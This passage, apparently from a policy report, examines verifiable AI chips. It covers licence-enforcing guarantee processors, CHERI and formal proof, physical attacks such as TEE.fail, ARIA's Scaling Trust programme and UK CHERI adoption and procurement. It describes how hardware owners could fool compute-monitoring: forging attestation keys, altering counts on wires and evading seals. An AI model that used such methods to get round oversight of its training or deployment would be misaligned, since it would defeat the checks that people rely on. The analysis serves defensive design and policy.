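or 63% for 1,000 chips but only about 10% for 100. Sampling is thus a reasonable defence against cheating on a large training run, which would take many thousands of altered chips. It offers little against the theft of a model, for which one might be enough.

### Sabotage, abuse and older chips

A processor that can stop an accelerator is an attractive target. An enemy who found a bug in it might shut down a country's AI data centres, or introduce small errors into their calculations, much as the Stuxnet malware quietly damaged Iranian centrifuges. Petrie and Aarne answer that the processor can be much simpler than the accelerator and open for anyone to inspect. Petrie and colleagues add that the circuit that destroys the chip should be separate and impossible to trigger remotely. They also offer a version that only verifies and cannot block anything, which is much safer but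 cannot enforce the licence rule.

Whoever issues licences could also abuse them, since a licence that a chip needs for all its work is in effect a remote off switch. Requiring several governments' signatures prevents any one of them from using it alone, but security fixes need the same signatures. If updates need k of n signatures, k governments together can impose a bad rule, and n − k + 1 can block a good one. With three of five, both take three governments. If all five must sign, any one of them can block a repair. Aarne and Petrie describe a scenario in which a state secretly finds a bug that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign the fix.

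Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent set of basic rights, such as allowing small clusters to run without a licence, but nobody could reliably fix a mistake in them. Programming limits on what future rules may contain has a bigger problem, since it needs a precise definition of a "backdoor" that can never change. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for early versions, so the protection against abuse would be mostly political.

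Chips already sold have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie would register them in a census, recall and retrofit some, and inspect data centres for unregistered clusters. They would leave gaming GPUs alone, because a stockpile large enough to matter would be conspicuous. Existing chips would also become a smaller share of the total. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA's total installed computing power rises 2.3-fold each year, and at that rate today's chips would make up about 8% of the total in three years. Those chips could still train models as large as today's, so a treaty meant to cap AI at its present level would have to control them, though a treaty about the next generation could largely ignore them.

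### What CHERI and formal proof could contribute

Petrie and Aarne list buffer overflows in firmware among the main threats, but neither their technical report nor the overview mentions CHERI. The connection to CHERI is inferred from the design's requirements, which the table compares with what CHERI and machine-checked proofs can do.

| Requirement | CHERI | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| An owner's messages and files cannot hijack the firmware | Yes, if the compartments are set up well | Yes, for programs small enough to verify |
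| The processor accepts only properly signed licences and updates | No | Yes, if the specification is complete |
| The log never understates the work it records | Keeps other code from changing the log | Yes, given a true local count |
| The local count matches the accelerator's work | No | Only with a verified counting circuit |
| Only approved firmware starts | No | Covers the start-up code, but not the chip or key |
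| Timing and power use do not leak the key | No | Some timing leaks |
| Voltage dips and lasers cannot disturb a check | No | No |
| The enclosure detects an intruder | No | No |

CHERI fits the requirement that the guarantee processor resist hijacking, because the processor has to read declarations, logs and licences from an owner who may want to break it. The most likely way to use CHERI here is through OpenTitan, which Petrie and Aarne name as a possible starting point. OpenTitan's next version will use a CHERIoT core, which could check licences and hold keys, but the 30-megabyte log of a very large cluster would not fit in the memory of a CHERIoT device. Recomputing the accelerator's work would need a far more powerful circuit. A practical guarantee processor would probably combine a small CHERI controller with larger parts that it supervises.

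The rule for accepting updates is a good candidate for proof because it is short and precise. Petrie and Aarne sketch code that counts valid signatures from different authorised parties and accepts the update when there are enough. A proof that the code does this would be useful but incomplete, because an old version with a known bug also has valid signatures. The specification must therefore also reject versions older than the one installed, a protection that Petrie and Aarne list as a separate hardware feature. Their roadmap allows 10 to 40 person-years for designing the processor and includes attacks by a hired team, but no formal proof, so proofs would apparently add to their plan and its budget.

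Neither method can handle the last two rows of the table, which the licence rule depends on. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break the best enclosures available today, and they cannot estimate what it would cost per chip. If a specialist laboratory needs several weeks to alter one accelerator, falsifying a training run on 10,000 of them is infeasible. But if a technician can do it in an hour, the licence would restrain only owners who were already willing to comply.

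## Physical attacks and ARIA's work on tamper-resistant hardware

CHERI and machine-checked proofs limit what programs can do. The theorem about Morello, for example, covers any sequence of instructions that an attacker might run inside a compartment. But someone who opens the machine can change its contents without running an instruction. Suppose a chip keeps its running total of operations in an ordinary memory module, and the owner alters the total on the wires between the module and the processor. The chip then signs the wrong total, but no capability check fails and the theorem remains true, because no program has written to that address.

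The designers of CHERIoT exclude physical attacks for this reason, and the Morello theorem assumes nobody has attached a debugger. Proofs about circuits are similarly limited because they treat every wire as exactly 0 or 1. A brief dip in the supply voltage can make a real circuit skip a step that the verified design always performs, such as rejecting a bad signature.

Trusted execution environments look better suited to the problem, since they are supposed to keep out even the machine's administrator. Intel sells them as SGX and TDX, AMD as SEV-SNP and Nvidia as Confidential Compute. All three companies promise to protect data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system's kernel. But all three exclude physical attacks from their threat models, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article.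 The article adds that companies using these products often misunderstand or exaggerate the protection.

The exclusion makes commercial sense because a cloud company locks its building and has little to gain from spying on its customers. In the treaty example, however, the company that runs the building is itself under suspicion.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the connection between processor and memory. The first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which worked on DDR5, the memory used in the latest servers. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* credits the work to Daniel Genkin, an associate professor there.

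TEE.fail uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* puts the new device at under $1,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier 2025) describes an attack that takes three minutes. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of the operating system's kernel, which are serious obstacles for an outsider, but the machine's owner already has both.

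Intel and AMD encrypt what the processor writes to memory, so the recorded traffic ought to be useless. The weakness lies in the encryption mode, AES-XTS, which SC Media describes as deterministic. If k is the processor's secret key, then data m written to address a always appears on the wires as

c = E_k(a, m).

The same data at the same address therefore always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt the data can still tell when a value repeats. The values a program stores while it computes a signature depend on its private key, so enough of these repetitions can reveal the key. Mixing a fresh counter into each encryption would hide the repetitions, but the processor would have to store and protect the counters. At 8 bytes for every 64-byte block of data, they would take up an eighth more memory and add memory traffic.

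The researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including the newest version of SEV-SNP, which has a feature meant to hide encrypted data from the rest of the system. In some cases, they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy, according to their website, as quoted in The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). Anyone who holds such a key can sign a statement that software ran when it did not.

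The researchers also used the stolen keys against Nvidia's confidential computing, and ran AI workloads on a GPU without any protection while the attestation checks still passed. They did not have to break the GPU itself, since the system relied on the CPU's attestation of the software that controlled the GPU. This is the failure described earlier, in which the owner alters the hardware without being detected, and it happened on products that cloud companies sell for AI.

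The result matters most for the quickest of the four options that Petrie and Aarne compared, which is to run the monitoring software in a trusted execution environment on the server. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, at eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If three minutes per server is right, one technician would need about 63 hours for all of them, plus time to take over the system software and analyse the recordings. If inspectors did not tie each report to a registered machine, the keys from one server might be enough to forge reports for the rest.

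SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. Their position is consistent with their threat models, but it means a buyer who needs protection from the hardware's owner cannot expect it from these products.

Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a different remedy, a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance. It requires two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data centre operator, so that a customer can check that the machine is in a properly guarded building. Intel has announced something similar, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Both should help a customer who trusts the cloud company but worries about a stolen or misplaced server. Neither would help a rival state, because the operator it suspects is the one endorsing the machine.

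The interposer would not fit between a data-centre GPU and its main memory, because the memory sits next to the processor inside the same package. An owner would need finer tools to reach those wires, though no public measurement shows how much finer. Owners can also attack through software. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data (2023), and HyperTheft, which extracted the weights of AI models (2024). In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's own program, which let an owner load malicious microcode. A proof that AMD's code followed its specification might not have revealed this flaw if the specification named the same hash.

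### Evidence, resistance and response

A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A seal that breaks or a coating that nobody can restore does this, if inspectors check it against a record of the original. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or probe because of its materials, its shielding or the small size of its wiring. A tamper-responding device detects an intrusion as it happens and responds, usually by erasing its keys. Designers can combine the three, as in the secure enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose.

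TEE.fail illustrates the differences between tamper evidence, resistance and response. After the attack, the owner can unplug the interposer and leave the server as it was. A tamper-evident seal over the memory slots would reveal this, but memory modules fail, and an inspector would have to attend every replacement or accept a broken seal. Moving the memory into the processor's package would make the server more tamper-resistant, but nobody could then replace the memory. A tamper-responding server could wipe its attestation key whenever the case was opened. It would need a battery to detect tampering while switched off, and a knock or a temperature change would sometimes trigger it. If each device had one false alarm in 1,000 years of use, a data centre with 100,000 of them would still lose 100 a year.

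Some hardware already resists physical attack fairly well. Flashbots' *Zero Trust Execution Environments* describes smart cards, trusted platform modules and secure elements (small chips that guard keys in phones and payment cards) as better protected than trusted execution products. These chips lack the computing power to run an AI workload, but one could hold an accelerator's signing key. The owner would then attack the wires that carry the count to the signing chip, because the chip signs whatever count it receives.

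Flashbots' *Physically Secure Hardware* asks whether anyone can build a processor that handles complex workloads and withstands physical attack. Flashbots argues that this is hard to answer because manufacturers are secretive and academics face practical obstacles to running experiments, which leaves outsiders with ideas and marketing claims about countermeasures. The same problems help explain why Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost of breaking an enclosure.

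### Chip fingerprints

If a chip stores its private key permanently, a patient owner can search the hardware for it. A physically unclonable function (PUF) instead lets the chip rebuild the key from its own manufacturing variations each time it starts.

One common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell stores a 0 or a 1 using two tiny circuits that push against each other. Designers draw the two circuits identically, but a factory cannot make them exactly equal, and the stronger one determines the cell's value at power-on. Most cells take the same value every time. The values of a few hundred cells, read before any program uses them, form a pattern unique to that chip, which even the manufacturer cannot choose.

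The pattern varies slightly with temperature and age. Suppose a chip has 256 such cells and 10% of them change between readings. Two readings of the same chip then differ in about 26 cells, with a standard deviation of 5, while readings of two different chips differ in about 128, with a standard deviation of 8. If an inspector accepts any reading within 64 cells of the recorded pattern, that threshold is about eight standard deviations from both averages, so the inspector is very unlikely to reject the right chip or accept a wrong one. This assumes that the cells vary independently, which is only roughly true of real cells.

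A cryptographic key must be exactly right, so the chip also needs error correction. At the factory, the chip reads its pattern w, picks a random key k, encodes k with an error-correcting code C, and stores

h = w ⊕ C(k),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. At a later start it reads w′ = w ⊕ e, where e marks the cells that have changed, and computes

w′ ⊕ h = C(k) ⊕ e.

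The code removes the errors and returns k. An owner who opens the chip while it is off finds only h, which does not reveal the key if the designers chose the code well.

This is also attractive for a treaty, because the chip can generate a key that the factory never learns. Someone still has to certify that the key came from a genuine chip and not from a program on a laptop.

ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) gives chip fingerprints as an example of security based on nature, and claims that they guard against physical tampering. They do this only if the tampering changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint comes from the material of a coating, drilling through the coating changes the fingerprint, so the coating acts as a seal that nobody can replace with a copy. A fingerprint in one corner of a processor does not change when somebody records the traffic between the processor and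 its memory. A chip's secret key also has to be inside the chip while the chip uses it, and the TEE.fail attack extracted keys from running machines.

### Scaling Trust

*Trust Everything, Everywhere* is the founding document of the ARIA research area that contains Safeguarded AI and a newer programme, Scaling Trust. It argues that encryption and digital signatures made online trade possible but do not extend to the physical world, where a buyer might want proof that a machine made a part as claimed. It cites a proposal by Glaser and colleagues that would let inspectors confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. Counting the operations in a rival's training run raises much the same problem.

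Scaling Trust has a budget of £49.8 million. Its director is Alex Obadia, who co-founded Flashbots before he joined ARIA. The goal is for AI agents to negotiate and trade on behalf of people who do not trust each other. For example, an agent might have to agree a price with a competitor's agent without disclosing the most its user would pay.

The programme has three tracks:

- The Arena is a competition. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on it describes a physical space in Britain where agents will run small businesses and other teams will win rewards for finding their weaknesses. ARIA has set aside £8 million for prizes.
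- Tooling pays for open-source agents and components. These include software that turns a user's wishes into a precise security policy, negotiates a joint policy with the other side, designs a protocol to carry it out, and reports on the result.
- Fundamental Research pays for theory and for new security mechanisms.

The third track covers hardware in a part named Cyber-Physical Primitives. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) lists three interests for this part: authenticated readings from sensors, physical properties such as PUFs as roots of trust, and adapting secure enclaves and tamper-resistant hardware to new uses, such as a tamper-resistant sensor. ARIA planned to fund one research centre with about £2–3 million, and possibly some smaller projects. Even £3 million is only 6% of the programme's budget.

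### The projects on physical trust

ARIA first funded 14 short discovery projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* discovery page lists them, and about half concern the physical world, judging by their titles and leaders. In 2026 ARIA announced seven projects in the Tooling track, two of which concern the physical world. The table lists both groups.

| Project | Lead | Group |
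|---|---|---|
| Cryptographically verifiable supply chain data | Martin Kleppmann, University of Cambridge | Discovery |
| Trusted Molecular Memory | Larissa Pschetz, University of Edinburgh | Discovery |
| Living Proof | Kimia Witte, University of Strathclyde | Discovery |
| Untrustworthy Things Everywhere, on industrial infrastructure | Awais Rashid, Hacktonics | Discovery |
| Who am I? Digital identity in embodied AI | Mary Maller, Inversed Tech | Discovery |
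| Cyber-physical security community | Jamie Croucher, Society of Technological Advancements | Discovery |
| Physical-Layer Trust, on groups of robots | Suet Lee, Autodiscovery | Discovery |
| Manufacturing Grounding for Cyber-Physical Trust | Sebastian Pattinson and Douglas Brion, Matta | Tooling |
| Physical Watermarking | Amanda Prorok, University of Cambridge | Tooling |

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the watermarking team hides identifying marks in robots' movements, and Matta will supply data from automated manufacturing. Other Tooling teams are using trusted execution environments to build sandboxes for agents. If those sandboxes run on today's commercial products, a hardware owner with an interposer could attack them too.

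Outside the programme, ARIA gives smaller grants of up to £500,000, known as opportunity seeds. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven under Obadia. Two develop new PUFs, one made from quantum dots at the University of Sheffield and the other from random DNA at Imperial College London. INSIGNIA, from the company Instruct3D, concerns supply chains and is probably the project ARIA describes as printing markers deep inside a component to prove where it came from. The other eight deal with digital provenance, laboratory instruments, groups of robots and several problems in biology.

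The call for seeds that closed in July 2026 was more relevant to AI chips than the projects ARIA has listed. Innovate UK Business Connect reported that it named silicon security as a field of interest. In the call, ARIA also asked whether quantum effects in a coating could give instant, unforgeable evidence of a break-in. An accelerator's enclosure needs this kind of coating. None of the eleven listed project titles mentions one, although a physical unclonable function (PUF) made from quantum dots might serve as part of a seal.

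### How much of this concerns AI chips

ARIA has not listed any Scaling Trust project on accelerators, their firmware or their enclosures. The first two teams in the Fundamental Research track work on cryptography and complexity theory, for example on models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. The planned centre for Cyber-Physical Primitives had not appeared on ARIA's list by October 2026.

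ARIA has so far published mostly plans and talks, and no measurements of how well any device resists a physical attack. These include a programme thesis, the call for proposals, a first specification of the Arena, and recordings of a workshop and of the discovery teams' presentations. In the call, ARIA expected the Arena to be live in the last quarter of 2026, but it now expects early 2027. At the workshop, held in the same month as TEE.fail, Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots gave a talk titled "Hardness in silicon", so the programme's designers were aware of the subject. Teams must release their software under open-source licences, which would let outsiders inspect any of it that later proves useful for chips.

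The rules of the two programmes also leave a gap in funding for safety-focused research on physical attacks. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a set of answers for applicants, confirms that hardware security is in scope, but says that "this is not an AI safety programme" and sends proposals with too much emphasis on safety to Safeguarded AI. The cybersecurity call in Safeguarded AI excludes physical side channels and supply-chain tampering. *Scaling Trust* directs research on a new security mechanism with no application to AI agents to the opportunity seeds, which have a limit of £500,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a retrofitted version of their design would cost $10–100 million.

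*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, an August 2026 essay by tomsmilton, argues that Britain should back verification technology next, as it backed its AI Security Institute, for economic and diplomatic reasons. This is one commentator's view, but it is consistent with ARIA's lists, which include no such project. Applicants to Scaling Trust could still propose an enclosure for accelerators as a way for one party's agents to trust the machines that run another's. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter, with the next cut-off on 31 October 2026, and plans a second full call for mid-2027.

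## Who has adopted CHERI, and what evaluations and surveys show

CHERI is closer to being a product companies can buy than any other secure hardware Britain has funded. The consultancy RSM began evaluating DSbD for the government in 2020. It also studied possible buyers on behalf of DSIT in 2024 and finished the final evaluation of DSbD for UKRI in July 2025. The first commercial CHERI microcontrollers appeared in 2026.

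### DSbD's results against its targets

RSM set out the steps by which the programme's funding should lead to prototypes, then products, and eventually fewer cyberattacks, and looked for evidence that each step had happened. It had no comparison group of unfunded companies. RSM and UKRI had agreed early on that finding one was impossible, because DSbD funded few projects and rejected applicants could not have built similar hardware by themselves. RSM could therefore establish what happened during the programme, but not how much would have happened without it.

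For the final round of the evaluation, RSM interviewed 25 people, of whom 21 had received DSbD money and only two were outside experts. The investment and jobs figures came largely from UKRI, which ran the programme. The evaluation therefore relies heavily on sources with an interest in a good result.

RSM's evaluation also itemises £72.5 million of spending, of which £37.5 million went to Morello. Six industrial demonstrations received £11.8 million, nine academic projects £9.6 million, and software development £8.2 million. A social science centre that studied why firms adopt secure technology received £3.6 million, and the scheme that gave companies access to boards received £1.8 million. RSM gives no amount for lowRISC's grant to develop the Sonata and Symphony boards, which turned out to be important.

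| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private co-investment | £117 million | £238 million |
| Money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Postgraduate degrees | 30 | 54 |
| Companies that rated the Morello board positively | 200 | Missed |
| Private investment in products by 2027 | £800 million | £238 million so far, with £190 million more forecast |

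The £238 million is twice the target only if very different kinds of spending are counted together. About £102 million is extra money that companies put into funded projects, mostly Arm's spending on Morello, and £4.4 million is what companies pledged as their share of project costs. The remaining £132 million is "aligned" investment, or spending on related work that DSbD is supposed to have prompted. Its sources include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the European processor designer Codasip.

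Without a comparison group, nobody can test whether DSbD prompted this spending. Microsoft began CHERIoT without DSbD money, and RSM reports that a customer prompted Codasip's work on CHERI. Without the aligned investment, the total is about £107 million, slightly below the target. RSM thinks the £238 million is conservative because several companies would not disclose what they had spent. DSIT gives different totals of over £80 million from the government and £200 million from industry.

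The jobs figure is also hard to interpret. RSM estimates that the 405 jobs contribute £29.6 million to the economy, based on the average output of a worker in a very small cybersecurity firm (£73,118 a year). But RSM says it is unclear how many of these jobs are additional, since people with such skills would probably have found other work.

The programme could not have met its target of 200 positive ratings, because fewer than 200 businesses took part. The scheme for testing boards reached 51 businesses, nearly all of them small. RSM reports that 80% of respondents to a UKRI survey in the winter of 2022–23 rated Morello positively, but there were only 14 respondents, six of them businesses. All six businesses thought CHERI would raise productivity, but only two estimated by how much, one saying 10% and the other 50%.

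RSM judged DSbD a success against its initial objectives for activities and outputs. That seems right, since Morello works and researchers have tested it thoroughly. RSM could not measure any effect on cyberattacks, exports or productivity, because no product was on the market. The 31 pieces of software the projects produced had not become commercial products either. Some project leaders told RSM they would continue working on CHERI only if industry took an interest or the government provided more money.

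### Why the route through phones stalled

The original business case relied on Arm. If Arm put CHERI into a reference design (a standard processor that other companies license) and one of the major operating systems supported it, the technology would reach hundreds of millions of devices. The plan's advantage was that very few companies had to agree, but any one of them could stop it.

By 2025 RSM considered this route unlikely in the medium term, mainly because of the software work involved and the space CHERI takes up on a chip. The database ports described earlier changed fewer than one line in a thousand, but moving a phone to CHERI means recompiling and testing a complete operating system and a huge number of apps. DSIT estimated that a company such as Google or Apple would need many thousands, if not millions, of engineering hours. CHERI would also have to compete for chip space with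 features that customers ask for, and although many consumers worry about security, few will pay extra for it. Arm told the evaluators that it remained interested, and it is designing its own compartment technology to be compatible with CHERI.

Both problems were less severe for small processors. Microsoft published its microcontroller version of CHERI in September 2022, and DSbD awarded lowRISC a grant for test boards in August 2023. The last group of companies in the board scheme received Sonata boards, which cost about £340 each, instead of Morello boards, which cost around $10,000. All seven companies had ideas for using Sonata after the scheme ended, but they had been funded to experiment, so their ideas are weak evidence of future products.

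RSM expected three companies to release CHERI processors in 2025: Codasip, SCI Semiconductor and Secqai, a British firm that had moved into CHERI from quantum encryption. None had done so by the end of the evaluation.

### Why firms hesitate

RSM's 2024 study for DSIT examined five sectors and found that the obstacles were mostly economic:

- Mobile devices: adoption was unlikely in the near term, for the reasons above.
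- Telecoms networks: equipment is expensive and stays in use for years, so new hardware arrives slowly. CHERI could pay for itself if it reduced the cost of maintenance.
- Embedded systems: this was the most promising sector, because the processors are cheap and simple and many products have little old code. The best case is a completely new product whose developers write all its software for CHERI.
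- Defence: there was clear interest, and the government is the customer. Secrecy makes it harder for one project to learn from another.
- Cars: the danger of an attacker taking control of a vehicle gives makers a strong reason to act, but supply chains are complicated and safety rules differ between countries.

RSM found that most of the people who knew about CHERI were engineers and security specialists, and that the senior managers who decide what to buy did not know about it. Companies in the board scheme had shown that the technology worked but had done less to show that it was worth the money. The scheme's grants were too small to attract large companies.

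The study's survey had 14 respondents, 11 of whom had heard of CHERI. RSM warns that such surveys tend to overstate awareness because organisations already involved with CHERI help to distribute them. In an earlier survey, from 2022, only 9% of respondents were familiar with CHERI, while slightly more than 25% recognised the name.

RSM's account is of limited use for AI hardware because data centres are not among its five sectors. The study's market figures show that servers, data centres and storage accounted for $78 billion of chip sales in 2022, almost as much as cars. A GPU maker's reasons for rejecting CHERI could be quite different from a phone maker's. An accelerator, for example, has plenty of room for small controllers, and its maker writes the firmware itself.

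### From boards to products

DSIT has continued to fund CHERI since DSbD wound down. Between October 2024 and March 2025 it spent £1.8 million on test hardware, the last group in the board scheme and further testing on Morello. In May 2025 it announced contracts worth up to £4.5 million in total for developing chips and finding their first customers.

PA Consulting runs the resulting deployment programme. According to Ravishankar, who presented it at a CHERI conference, the firm began in July 2025 by comparing seven sectors. It listed 25 high-risk subsystems and narrowed them to six near-term uses. By the end of the year it had spoken to more than 30 organisations and collected 15 letters of support. Four projects went forward, two in defence and two in energy. They aim to reach level 8 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, at which a complete system has passed its tests and is ready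 for use. Letters of support do not commit organisations to buying anything, so orders from any of the 15 would be better evidence of adoption.

PA Consulting (2026) announced the CHERI Adoption Collective, a wider group, in March. Its members include BT, National Grid and the energy company SSE, with Codasip, EnSilica and SCI Semiconductor as chip suppliers. The announcement does not mention any cloud provider or maker of AI chips.

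SCI has made the most visible progress. Its founders include David Chisnall, one of CHERIoT's designers at Microsoft. It announced its plan for a commercial chip around August 2024. Embedded Computing Design (2026) reported in March that SCI would show the first ICENI chips at a trade fair in Germany, and that a factory in Dresden makes them. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) adds that by September the company had 35 staff, orders worth over £2 million, and partnerships with Google Research and Microsoft. It calls ICENI the world's first memory-safe chip, although Arm's Morello, which was made only for research, came earlier.

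The same article puts SCI's government contracts at £7.7 million. SCI may have won a government call for a CHERI innovation centre, which was worth the same amount, but Tech.eu does not name the contracts. Some of the £5 million also came from a regional investment fund that the state-owned British Business Bank set up. Unless the orders and contracts overlap, SCI has so far earned far more from the state than from other customers. This is normal for a young company with an unfamiliar product, but ICENI's sales do not yet show much private demand.

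The status of Codasip's CHERI processor is less clear. In October 2023 the company announced the X730, the first commercial processor design with CHERI, and DSIT's 2024 study described it as released. A year later RSM wrote that nobody could yet buy it. Codasip sells designs for other companies to put in their chips, so even a finished design reaches the market only when a customer builds a chip around it. Codasip founded the CHERI Alliance and was one of the suppliers in PA Consulting's group in March 2026.

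Both Codasip's processors and SCI's chips use RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may extend, so two companies can build CHERI processors that need different compilers and operating systems. A common standard would let one compiler serve all of them and give buyers a second supplier. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) gives interim results from a DSIT-funded CHERI Alliance study of worldwide adoption. It lists RISC-V standardisation among the main advances, because it reduces this fragmentation, but still lists standardisation and the supply chain among the main obstacles.

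The other obstacles Finney lists are a shortage of chips, especially ones that can run Linux, gaps in Linux software, too few examples of use, and developer tools that differ from one another. The advances he lists include ICENI, which he still called a prototype in April, and chips in design at other companies. DSIT wanted an independent view of adoption, but the CHERI Alliance exists to encourage adoption and was gathering opinions partly at its own conference. The list of obstacles is probably more reliable than the list of advances, since the Alliance has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

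### Public money for AI chips

The government now spends far more on AI chips than it ever spent on CHERI. In June 2026 it published a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. According to DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million is for a national supercomputer due in 2030, and £400 million of that will buy chips. *Government announces UK AI hardware plan*, from the technology trade association techUK, divides the £400 million into two parts. Up to £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy new kinds of chips for running trained AI models if companies can make them. Up to £250 million is for other specialised hardware. The British Business Bank will put up to £150 million into a fund for hardware companies, and the rest of the plan's money pays for research and training.

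ITPro's *UK’s AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry* reports that at least £20 million of the research money will expand the Scaling Inference Lab, which ARIA runs with CommonAI. The lab lets companies test new hardware in working AI servers. ARIA's Scaling Compute programme looks for much cheaper ways to do AI computing.

This policy continued after the change of prime minister in the summer. The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026) reported in July that Andy Burnham's new government was making AI chips part of its industrial strategy and linking them to national security. DSIT had singled out two start-ups, Fractile and Olix, which had together raised more than £320 million. In November the government's investment arm for AI and the British Business Bank invested in Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank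 invest in British firm* (2026).

None of the commitments that techUK lists requires memory safety, attestation or any other way to verify what a chip has done. techUK describes the lab's purpose as demonstrating performance. Its short summary might omit a technical condition, and the tenders for the supercomputer could still include one. But security of this kind was evidently not a selling point of the plan, although the government had been funding CHERI for seven years and ARIA had commissioned a design for verifiable AI chips.

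Raconteur's *UK AI funding* reports that the plan also doesn't oblige the government to buy chips from British companies, although ministers say they want British designs in the machine.

### Procurement as a way to create demand

DSbD tried to break the market's deadlock by paying for hardware and software, but CHERI still lacked customers. A government could create demand by buying CHERI products or making memory safety a condition of its contracts.

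What companies have said gives this some support. RSM's interviewees mentioned government influence, through regulation, standards or policy, more often than any other outside factor. Ravishankar reports that suppliers responded strongly when several buyers signalled interest together, and that projects moved fastest when they had a target date, such as a scheduled replacement of old equipment. PA Consulting has an interest in this conclusion because DSIT pays it to coordinate buyers. Still, the conclusion is plausible for chips, because the design costs millions before the first sale and each further chip is cheap.

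The supercomputer has such a date. It would also be a good opportunity technically, because a start-up's AI chip is close to the best case in the 2024 study, a new product with little old code. Petrie and Aarne thought owners might accept security hardware that added 1–2% to the price of a chip. That would be £4–8 million on £400 million of purchases, about as much as DSIT offered in its 2025 contracts for CHERI.

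RSM's interviewees doubted that the government could mandate CHERI itself. They preferred a general standard for memory-safe technology and expected CHERI to become a leading way to meet it. In 2024, DSIT was similarly advised to ask suppliers for memory safety and explain which methods qualify.

How well this would work depends on how strict the standard is. If memory tagging qualifies, most suppliers will choose it, because it is easier to adopt. That would make ordinary servers more secure, but an AI chip's owner can keep attacking until a tag happens to match. If the standard requires protection that never depends on chance, and applies to existing C code, CHERI is almost the only way to meet it. The government would then be asking critical industries to depend on a few small suppliers, one of which has 35 staff. Makers of AI chips could also meet a strict standard without CHERI by writing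 new firmware in Rust.

Britain is also a small customer. DSIT expects the world market for AI chips to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and £400 million (about $550 million) is roughly 0.05% of that. Nvidia would not redesign a GPU for that amount. Fractile or Olix might, but a security requirement would take engineers away from getting a first chip to work, and could favour large foreign companies that already have security teams. The state will also own this supercomputer and has little need to prove to anyone how it uses it. The benefit would come later, if the same chips went into machines whose owners do have to prove how they use them.

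Attestation is probably the best condition to start with. Commercial AI hardware already offers it, so a tender could ask for it without favouring an untried technology. The tender could also ask suppliers to let independent experts inspect the firmware that the chip attests to. Memory-safe management controllers are a reasonable request for chips that companies are designing now for delivery in 2030. Requiring proof of how much computation a chip has done would be premature, because nobody has built a secure way to provide it.

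### How far the products are from an AI server

An AI server could use CHERI in several places, and the products are at different stages for each:

| Part of the server | Nearest CHERI product | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Small separate chip on the main board | ICENI | A server maker that chooses it |
| Management controllers inside the accelerator | CHERIoT-Ibex, an open-source core | An accelerator maker that builds it in and ports its firmware |
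| Board controller that runs Linux | CHERI-Mocha, on test hardware | A manufactured chip |
| Host processor | Morello, a research board | A commercial design from Arm or a rival |

The CHERI chip on the main board could come first, because a server maker could buy it like any other component. It might hold keys or control the power supply. It would be much harder to hijack than an ordinary microcontroller, but it could not observe the accelerator's work directly and would have to rely on whatever count it received. Protecting the count requires a CHERI core inside the accelerator, which only the accelerator's designer can put there.

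SCI's partnerships with Google and Microsoft are the most promising link to AI chips, since both companies design AI accelerators and run data centres. But Tech.eu gives no indication that the partnerships concern accelerators, and the chips may be for other equipment.

CHERI firmware would be unlikely to run in many AI servers before 2030, even if a large manufacturer decided now to put a CHERI controller in its accelerators. RSM expected three companies to sell CHERI processors in 2025, and the first to show a chip did so in March 2026. SCI took about two years to go from announcing a simple microcontroller to reporting orders for it, even though it started from an open-source core designed by Microsoft. An accelerator is far more complicated, and its maker would have to fit the controller into a new generation of chips and test all the firmware again.
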